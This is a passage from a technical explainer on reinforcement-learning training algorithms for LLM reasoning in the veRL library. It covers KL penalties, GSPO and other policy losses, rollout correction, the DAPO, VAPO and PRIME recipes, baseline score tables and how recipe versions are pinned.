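*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* shows that k3 is exactly an "unnormalized" KL divergence, a version for quantities that need not sum to 1. It also derives the weight for each form of KL when the samples come from an older policy, as they do after the first update on a batch. veRL's `kl_penalty` function does not apply these weights.

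With the default coefficient, these errors may matter little, because even a factor of −9 contributes only 0.009, while a typical advantage is around 1. The errors can matter more when the coefficient is large or the policy drifts far.

Some researchers weaken the penalty or drop it. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trained a small language model on simple arithmetic and found that a few "critical tokens" largely decided the outcome. Relaxing the penalty on those tokens made training more efficient, though this is narrow evidence. RLHF Book shows a run with no penalty and describes it as healthy. In that run, the distance from the reference policy rises and then fluctuates.

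Dropping the KL penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs. Dropping it is easiest to justify when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward model, the penalty still helps keep the policy away from unusual text that the reward model scores too highly.

### GSPO: one ratio per response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO should apply importance ratios to whole responses, as it does rewards, instead of to individual tokens. Importance weighting corrects for a change of policy only on average, over many samples from the same distribution. GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution, so its ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses.

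GSPO therefore computes a single ratio for the response, the geometric mean of its T token ratios:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

It clips this ratio and gives every token in the response the same weight. Averaging brings the ratio, s, very close to 1, so the clipping limits have to be much tighter. Zheng and colleagues used 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

If one token in a correct 1,000-token response becomes three times as likely and the others don't change, GRPO clips that token and keeps the other 999 in the update. In GSPO, the sequence-level ratio s is 3^(1/1000), or about 1.0011. This is above the upper clipping bound of 1.0004, so the whole response drops out of the update.

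Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO and GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. At equal compute, GSPO reached higher training rewards and did better on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces, even though the share of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times GRPO's. The Qwen team also used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

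The test model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. After each update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO trained properly only when the team stored the old choice of experts and reused it, a method called Routing Replay that requires extra memory and communication. GSPO didn't need it. These results are strong evidence for GSPO on mixture-of-experts models but weaker evidence for it on dense models.

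Later work questions the explanation more than the results. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics using GSPO's clipping, with and without its importance weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit seems to come from clipping whole responses. A response that stays within such tight limits usually has a ratio close to 1, so weighting by it changes little.

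*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO's single ratio for all tokens hides which tokens deserve credit, and that tight limits can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. The objection about credit is weaker than it looks, because GRPO also gives every token the same advantage, and its token ratios measure how far the policy has drifted rather than how much each token contributed. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, for tasks where advantages differ between tokens. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained on a series of tasks, chose GSPO as the only reinforcement learning algorithm for every stage.

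veRL added GSPO in *v0.6.0*. The `gspo` loss always averages within each response first, regardless of `loss_agg_mode`. It uses the same clip settings as `vanilla`, so leaving them at 0.2 effectively turns clipping off.

### Other losses

The remaining losses mostly change what happens to a token that has moved too far.

- **CISPO** (`cispo`) clips the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the log-probability. A token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5 gets no gradient from `vanilla`. Here it gets one with a weight of 1.2.
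- **SAPO** (`sapo`) replaces the hard limits with a smooth curve. The gradient is at full strength at a ratio of 1 and fades on either side, at rates that the user sets separately for positive and negative advantages.
- **GMPO** (`geo_mean`) takes a geometric mean, as GSPO does, but clips each token's log-ratio first. One extreme token then can't remove the whole response.
- **DPPO** (`dppo_tv` and `dppo_kl`) limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. If a token goes from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2 and `vanilla` clips it, although the policy has barely changed. A token that goes from 0.8 to 0.95 has a ratio of only 1.19 and passes. With a limit of 0.1, `dppo_tv` would allow the first change and stop the second.
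- **Clip-Cov** (`clip_cov`) and **KL-Cov** (`kl_cov`) look for tokens where advantage and log-probability are both far above average or both far below. Updates on these tokens make the policy more certain and less varied. By default each method acts on 0.02% of tokens, or two in 10,000. Clip-Cov picks them at random from those within a set range and removes their loss, whereas KL-Cov picks the most extreme and penalises them for moving away from the old policy.

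*Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that PPO, GRPO and DPPO share. The effect of changing one token's probability depends on how the update also changes the probabilities of later tokens, but a loss built from separate token ratios ignores this. The resulting error can grow with the square of the response length. Multiplying in all the later ratios would remove the error, but the product has very high variance. The paper's method, NFPO, includes only the next few ratios, and it matched or beat GRPO and DPPO on reasoning benchmarks. NFPO is not among the eleven losses in veRL's July code.

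### Rollout correction

All these losses compare the current policy with the old one, on the assumption that the old policy generated the responses. In practice, a fast generation engine such as vLLM or SGLang produces them, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron recomputes the probabilities. The engines use different code and often different numerical precision. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that they can give the same token significantly different probabilities even with identical weights. Asynchronous training widens the gap, because the generation engine may also have older weights.

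Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, attributes some training collapses to ignoring this gap between the rollout and training engines. veRL's correction uses three policies: the rollout policy that generated the text, the old policy as the trainer computes it, and the current policy. The usual importance ratio corrects for the change from the old policy to the current one. To account for the gap between the engines, the trainer also multiplies each token's loss by a second weight, the token's probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy.

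A few tokens with huge weights could dominate the update, so veRL truncates the weights, by default at 2. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* found that truncated weights improved training even at standard precision. Rejection is stricter and removes tokens or whole responses whose ratio falls outside a range. IcePop, which veRL added in version 0.8, sets a token's weight to zero if it falls outside a range but still counts the token when averaging.

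| Rollout probability | Old probability | Weight | Truncated at 2 | Rejection outside 0.5 to 2 | IcePop with 0.5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Removed | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Removed | 0 |

The user can also weight each response by the product of its token weights. Before truncation, this product corrects the mismatch without bias, whereas separate token weights leave an error that grows with response length. But the product varies far more, and a small mismatch per token compounds over a long response. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives the example of an average token ratio of 1.1, for which the product is about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. A rule that rejects large products would discard the long response and keep the short one, even though the mismatch per token is the same. The model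 would then learn mostly from short responses. Rejecting by the geometric mean avoids this, since the mean is 1.1 in both cases. As with GSPO, the limits then have to be tight, typically 0.999 to 1.001.

Li puts the extra computation for rollout correction at 1 to 3%. The `bypass_mode` option reduces computation by using the generation engine's probabilities as the old ones instead of recomputing them. The ordinary importance ratio then covers both the difference between the engines and the policy's change since generation, so the clipped loss needs no second weight. But where the two engines' probabilities for a token differ, its ratio can start outside the clip range, and the trainer may clip it before the policy has changed.

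## Recipes: DAPO, PRIME and the growth of the collection

Some methods change the order of work in a training step, so implementing them takes more than selecting another estimator or policy loss. DAPO may generate more responses several times before updating the policy, and PRIME trains a reward model alongside the policy. Developers package such methods as recipes, self-contained training programs built on veRL with their own scripts and sometimes their own trainer.

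### DAPO's four changes

DAPO stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) started from a plain GRPO run on the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which scored 30% on the AIME 2024 competition. DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size. The team, mostly from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, made four changes to GRPO and published the code and 17,000 training problems.

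The team rewrote the problems so that every answer is a whole number, which makes checking simple. For example, the answer to one problem was 11 − 2√6. The new version says the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, and there is no KL penalty.

| Change | veRL settings | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clip limit | `clip_ratio_low`, `clip_ratio_high` | 0.2, 0.28 |
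| Dynamic sampling | `algorithm.filter_groups.enable`, `algorithm.filter_groups.metric` | True, `acc` |
| Token-level averaging | `loss_agg_mode` | `token-mean` |
| Penalty on overlong responses | `len` and `penalty_factor` under `overlong_buffer` | 4,096 and 1.0 |

Only dynamic sampling needs the recipe's own trainer. The core library supports the other three changes through its settings and its `dapo` reward manager.

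In the DAPO team's first runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, fell quickly, and some groups contained nearly identical responses. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the upper clip limit, which restricts how much an update can raise a token's probability. At the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one step, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Raising the limit to 1.28 gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. A token that reached the limit at every step would go from 0.01 to 0.1 in 10 steps instead of 13. The team did not change the lower limit because loosening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

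As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct responses. The advantages in these groups are all zero, so they add nothing to the update. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards them, along with groups that contain only wrong responses, and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

GRPO's original loss averaging gave little penalty to long stretches of gibberish or repetition, and Yu and colleagues saw both entropy and response length grow unhealthily. They switched to averaging the loss over all tokens.

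**Length.** Instead of penalising only the responses that the length limit cuts off, DAPO introduces a penalty gradually. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens have no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens, it grows steadily from 0 to −1:

penalty = (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096

| Response length | Penalty | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
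| 20,480, cut off without an answer | −1 | – | −2 |

A correct response never scores below a wrong one, however long it is. The length penalty also depends on dynamic sampling. In a group where every response is correct, rewards would differ only because of length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify even small differences. Dynamic sampling filters on accuracy (`acc`) rather than total reward, so it removes these groups before they can train the policy on length alone.

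### What each change contributed

Yu and colleagues added the techniques one at a time and averaged each AIME score over 32 attempts. veRL's *Recipe* page for DAPO reports three later runs on 128 H800 GPUs.

| Configuration | Paper | veRL reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + ignoring responses that were cut off | 36 | – |
| + higher clip limit | 38 | – |
| + length penalty | 41 | 44 |
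| + token-level averaging | 42 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 52 |

The reproduction supports the paper's final score but not its estimates of how much each change contributed. Token-level averaging adds 1 point in the paper and 6 in veRL's runs, while dynamic sampling adds 8 in the paper and 2 in veRL's runs. Each configuration has only one score, so a difference of a few points could be chance variation between runs. The size of each gain may also depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

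According to the recipe's README, the paper's best run did not ignore cut-off responses (the change in the table's second row), because doing so overlaps with the length penalty. The recipe therefore leaves that technique out. The table does not show that the change was dropped for the best run.

### The cost of dynamic sampling

The paper's batches contain 512 prompts with 16 responses each. veRL's recipe draws 1,536 prompts at a time, set by `data.gen_batch_size`, to allow for discarded groups. If 40% of the groups have mixed results, one draw yields about 614 usable prompts, which is enough. If only 30% do, it yields about 461, and the trainer has to draw another 1,536 prompts. After the second draw, it has generated 49,152 responses for an update that uses 8,192. The setting `max_num_gen_batches` limits the number of draws.

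*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this overhead, but Yu and colleagues say the method hardly affected total training time. In a synchronous trainer, a few very long responses determine how long generation takes, so extra prompts can use GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. Their run also needed fewer steps to reach the same score. The argument is weaker when the trainer has to draw a second time, because it waits for the longest responses twice. It also doesn't apply to asynchronous trainers, which have less idle time to fill.

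The filter can also discard useful hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 responses fail and the filter drops the prompt from that batch. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but amplifies advantages according to difficulty.

### VAPO brings back the critic

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance Seed, argues that a critic that evaluates each token separately can do better than DAPO's single advantage per response, provided the critic is trained successfully. Training with ordinary PPO failed, and the policy stopped reasoning, gave short direct answers and scored 5 on AIME 2024. With the same Qwen2.5-32B base model, VAPO scored 60.4 and matched DAPO's score of 50 in 60% of the steps DAPO needed.

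Three of VAPO's changes repair the critic:

- **Pretraining.** The critic first trains for 50 steps on responses from a fixed policy. Without this, the score was 11.
- **Separate lambdas.** The critic learns from the full final reward (a lambda of 1), while the policy uses a lower lambda to reduce noise. Without the separation, the score was 33.
- **A lambda that depends on length.** With lambda fixed at 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct effect more than 100 tokens from the end, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. VAPO sets lambda to 1 − 1 ÷ (0.05 × length), which is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Without this rule, the score was 45.

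VAPO also uses DAPO's higher clip limit and token-level averaging. It scored 46 without the higher limit and 53 without the averaging. An extra loss that trains the model to imitate correct responses added about 6 points. Sampling 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, instead of one response to each of 8,192, added 5 points.

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is unlikely to be due to chance, because three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61. The critic may not account for the whole lead, since VAPO also adds the imitation loss, but VAPO still scored 54 without that loss. The results support using a carefully trained critic on long reasoning tasks, but offer little support for PPO with default settings. DAPO is easier to rerun because veRL's recipe collection has no VAPO entry.

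### PRIME: a reward for every token

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) gives feedback on individual tokens by another route. A process reward model scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer, but training one usually requires people to label the steps, or many extra responses to estimate their value. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that a model trained only on final outcomes can provide such scores if its reward has a particular form:

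token reward = β × log(p ÷ ρ)

Here p is the reward model's probability for the token, ρ is the reference model's, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in PRIME's experiments. The token's reward is 0.035 if p is 0.6 and ρ is 0.3, and −0.069 if p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.4.

The token rewards add up to the response's score, which a sigmoid function converts into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. Training raises the score for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. Individual tokens are not labeled, so the model must learn how to divide the credit among them. In the 2024 experiments, adding step labels from another dataset did not improve results further.

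In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built this idea into a training loop on veRL. One step goes as follows.

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a checker scores them. Maths answers get 0 or 1, and programs get the fraction of tests passed.
2. The trainer drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
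3. The reward model and the reference model compute the probability of every token, which gives the token rewards.
4. The trainer updates the reward model using the checker's scores.
5. The trainer combines token and outcome rewards into advantages and updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

By default, the combination uses RLOO for both parts. For the token part, the trainer subtracts a baseline from each token's reward, then sums the differences from that token to the end of the response. The baseline is the average token reward in the other responses. Suppose a three-token response has token rewards of 0.035, −0.069 and 0.020, and the baseline is 0.005. The sums are −0.029, −0.059 and 0.015. If this is the only correct response of four, its outcome advantage is 1, and adding this to each sum gives final advantages of 0.971, 0.941 and 1.015.

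In real responses the token part can be much larger. When the reward model gives an answer a 95% probability of being correct, the token rewards add up to about 2.9 before subtracting the baseline. That is nearly three times the checker's reward of 1, so the reward model's accuracy matters a lot.

That is why PRIME keeps training its reward model. Cui and colleagues also tried a reward model trained in advance on 500,000 extra responses and then frozen. Its accuracy was high at first but fell as the policy's responses changed. A reward model that started as a copy of the policy's starting checkpoint, and so gave every token a reward of zero at first, did better once it trained on the policy's latest responses.

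### PRIME's results and price

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first fine-tuned on worked solutions. It averaged 28.8 over seven maths and programming benchmarks before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps, the average was 36.9 with RLOO alone and 41.0 with PRIME, rising to 43.9 with PRIME after 592 steps. An earlier version of the paper by Cui and colleagues also gives the 240-step averages for other algorithms.

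| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

The gain appears with all four algorithms, which makes it more convincing than any single comparison. Results on individual benchmarks are noisier. On AIME 2024, for example, RLOO scored 20.0 (six of 30 problems) both with and without PRIME.

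A PRIME step took 680.3 seconds, compared with 530.7 for RLOO, and almost all of the difference came from updating the reward model. The paper puts the extra time at 24%, but its figures give 28%. PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it got there in about half the time. It needed no extra GPU memory, because veRL moves the other models to the CPU while the reward model trains.

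PRIME did less well over time when Cui and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and started from a base model. Scores rose very quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the responses had become less varied. DAPO's higher clip limit targets this loss of variety, though the paper doesn't test the two together.

### Reading veRL's baseline table

veRL's *Algorithm Baselines* lists scores that users can try to reproduce, most of them on GSM8K. A later edition adds GPG. The scores below are grouped by model. LoRA, which appears in two rows, trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

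| Model | GSM8K scores |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Untrained 23.9, fine-tuned 52.06, fine-tuned and then PPO 64.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Untrained 36.4, GRPO with LoRA 54.3, PPO 56.7, PRIME 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat | PPO 69.5 and 70.5, GRPO 71.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GPG 88, GRPO 89 to 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SPIN 92, GRPO with LoRA 93.4, ReMax 97 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | Untrained 83.7, RLOO 92.3 |

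The full list can't be used to rank the algorithms because the scores come from different models. ReMax scores 97 and PPO 56.7, but the ReMax model has 14 times as many parameters. Model size alone raises the score of GRPO with LoRA from 54.3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 96.0 at 72 billion. The list has no result for another algorithm on the model used with RLOO.

Comparing rows that share a model is fairer, and most of the gaps between them are small. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, GRPO's score varies by 0.8 points depending on the training engine, so its lead of 1 to 1.8 points over GPG is weak evidence that it is better. PRIME's lead of 2 points over PPO amounts to about 26 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. On DeepSeek's model, GRPO beat PPO by 0.9 points on the same AMD hardware.

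ReMax has the largest lead, but its row is also the most questionable. A 7-billion-parameter model outscores the 72-billion-parameter one, and the ReMax script link in an early edition of the page leads to a file named for a 3-billion-parameter model. Other settings also differ, including the response limit, which the log file names give as 512 tokens for PPO on DeepSeek's model and 1,024 for GRPO with LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B. For the DeepSeek rows, the evaluation accepted only answers that followed four hash marks, which may have lowered the scores.

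The table also lists scores of 36.3 for DAPO on AIME 2024, with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and 36.1 for PRIME on LeetCode programming problems. Users can check an installation against these scores, since a much lower score from the same script probably means there is a fault somewhere.

### From three algorithms to 27 recipes

veRL's documentation for version 0.2, from early 2025, gave results for PPO, GRPO and ReMax. The collection then grew quickly.

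| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | PRIME joins the main branch |
| March 2025 | DAPO's recipe appears, and version 0.3 includes PRIME, RLOO and ReMax |
| May 2025 | PF-PPO |
| July 2025 | The full ReTool recipe |
| 6 January 2026 | Most recipes move to a separate repository, verl-recipe |
| Mid-2026 | verl-recipe lists 27 recipes |

PRIME's exact date comes from its repository (2025), and veRL's *v0.3.0.post0 release* notes list PRIME among the new algorithms. PF-PPO filters out responses whose rewards may be unreliable and reuses good ones. ReTool trains models to decide when to use tools. By version 0.5, veRL's documentation also had recipe pages for the entropy work behind Clip-Cov and KL-Cov and for SPIN and SPPO, two self-play methods in which a model learns from comparisons involving its own responses. FlowRL, another of the 27, trains the policy to match the whole distribution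 of rewards so that it keeps exploring different solutions.

Methods that fit into a single function tended to enter the core library. RLOO, ReMax, OPO and GPG are advantage estimators, and Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are policy losses, although the entropy recipe still holds the scripts for their experiments. PF-PPO also has no recipe directory. PRIME, SPIN, SPPO, ReTool and FlowRL remain recipes, and DAPO is split between the core library and a recipe. Some recipes don't introduce new algorithms. For example, `r1_ascend` is for Huawei's Ascend chips, and `langgraph_agent` connects veRL to a toolkit for building agents.

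In January, tongyx361 (2026), in *[recipe] feat* (pull request 4795), moved the recipes to verl-recipe. The recipes still depend on the library, but the library should no longer depend on them. verl-recipe still appears as a folder inside veRL, but users have to download its contents with a separate Git command. Four modules stayed in `verl/experimental` because the team planned to merge them into the main library: `transfer_queue`, `fully_async_policy`, `one_step_off_policy` and `vla`.

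### What a pinned version preserves

Changes to the library can break a recipe or alter its results. In May 2025, for example, veRL changed the default weight of its entropy bonus, which rewards varied token choices, to zero. A script that relied on the old default would still run, but it would train the model differently.

Each recipe therefore has a file called `REQUIRED_VERL.txt`. According to the verl-recipe README, some files pin a release or an exact commit, a saved state of the code. Others belong to "rolling" recipes, which follow the library's main branch, and record the commits that were current when someone last refreshed the file. An installer reads the file and sets up the right version. For DAPO, this command selects the code behind the paper:

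`./install_verl.sh --recipe dapo --option reproduction`

For a rolling recipe, the recorded commit shows which code accompanied the recipe, but not that anyone completed a training run with it. A pin to a tested commit is better evidence, but it covers only veRL's own code, and the generation engine, GPU software and dataset can also affect a result. DAPO's recipe page is unusually thorough. For its 52% run, it lists the commit, software image, environment settings, script and training log.

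Pinning a recipe to an old version also keeps that version's bugs. The FlowRL option that installs version 0.4.0 and the SPIN baseline on 0.3.0.post1 both predate the 2026 repairs to the Math-Verify scorer. Both versions are also in the range that OSV's advisory lists for the unsafe `eval()` call. Checking a published number requires the old version, preferably on an isolated machine. For a new project, it is better to move the method to a current release and measure a new baseline.
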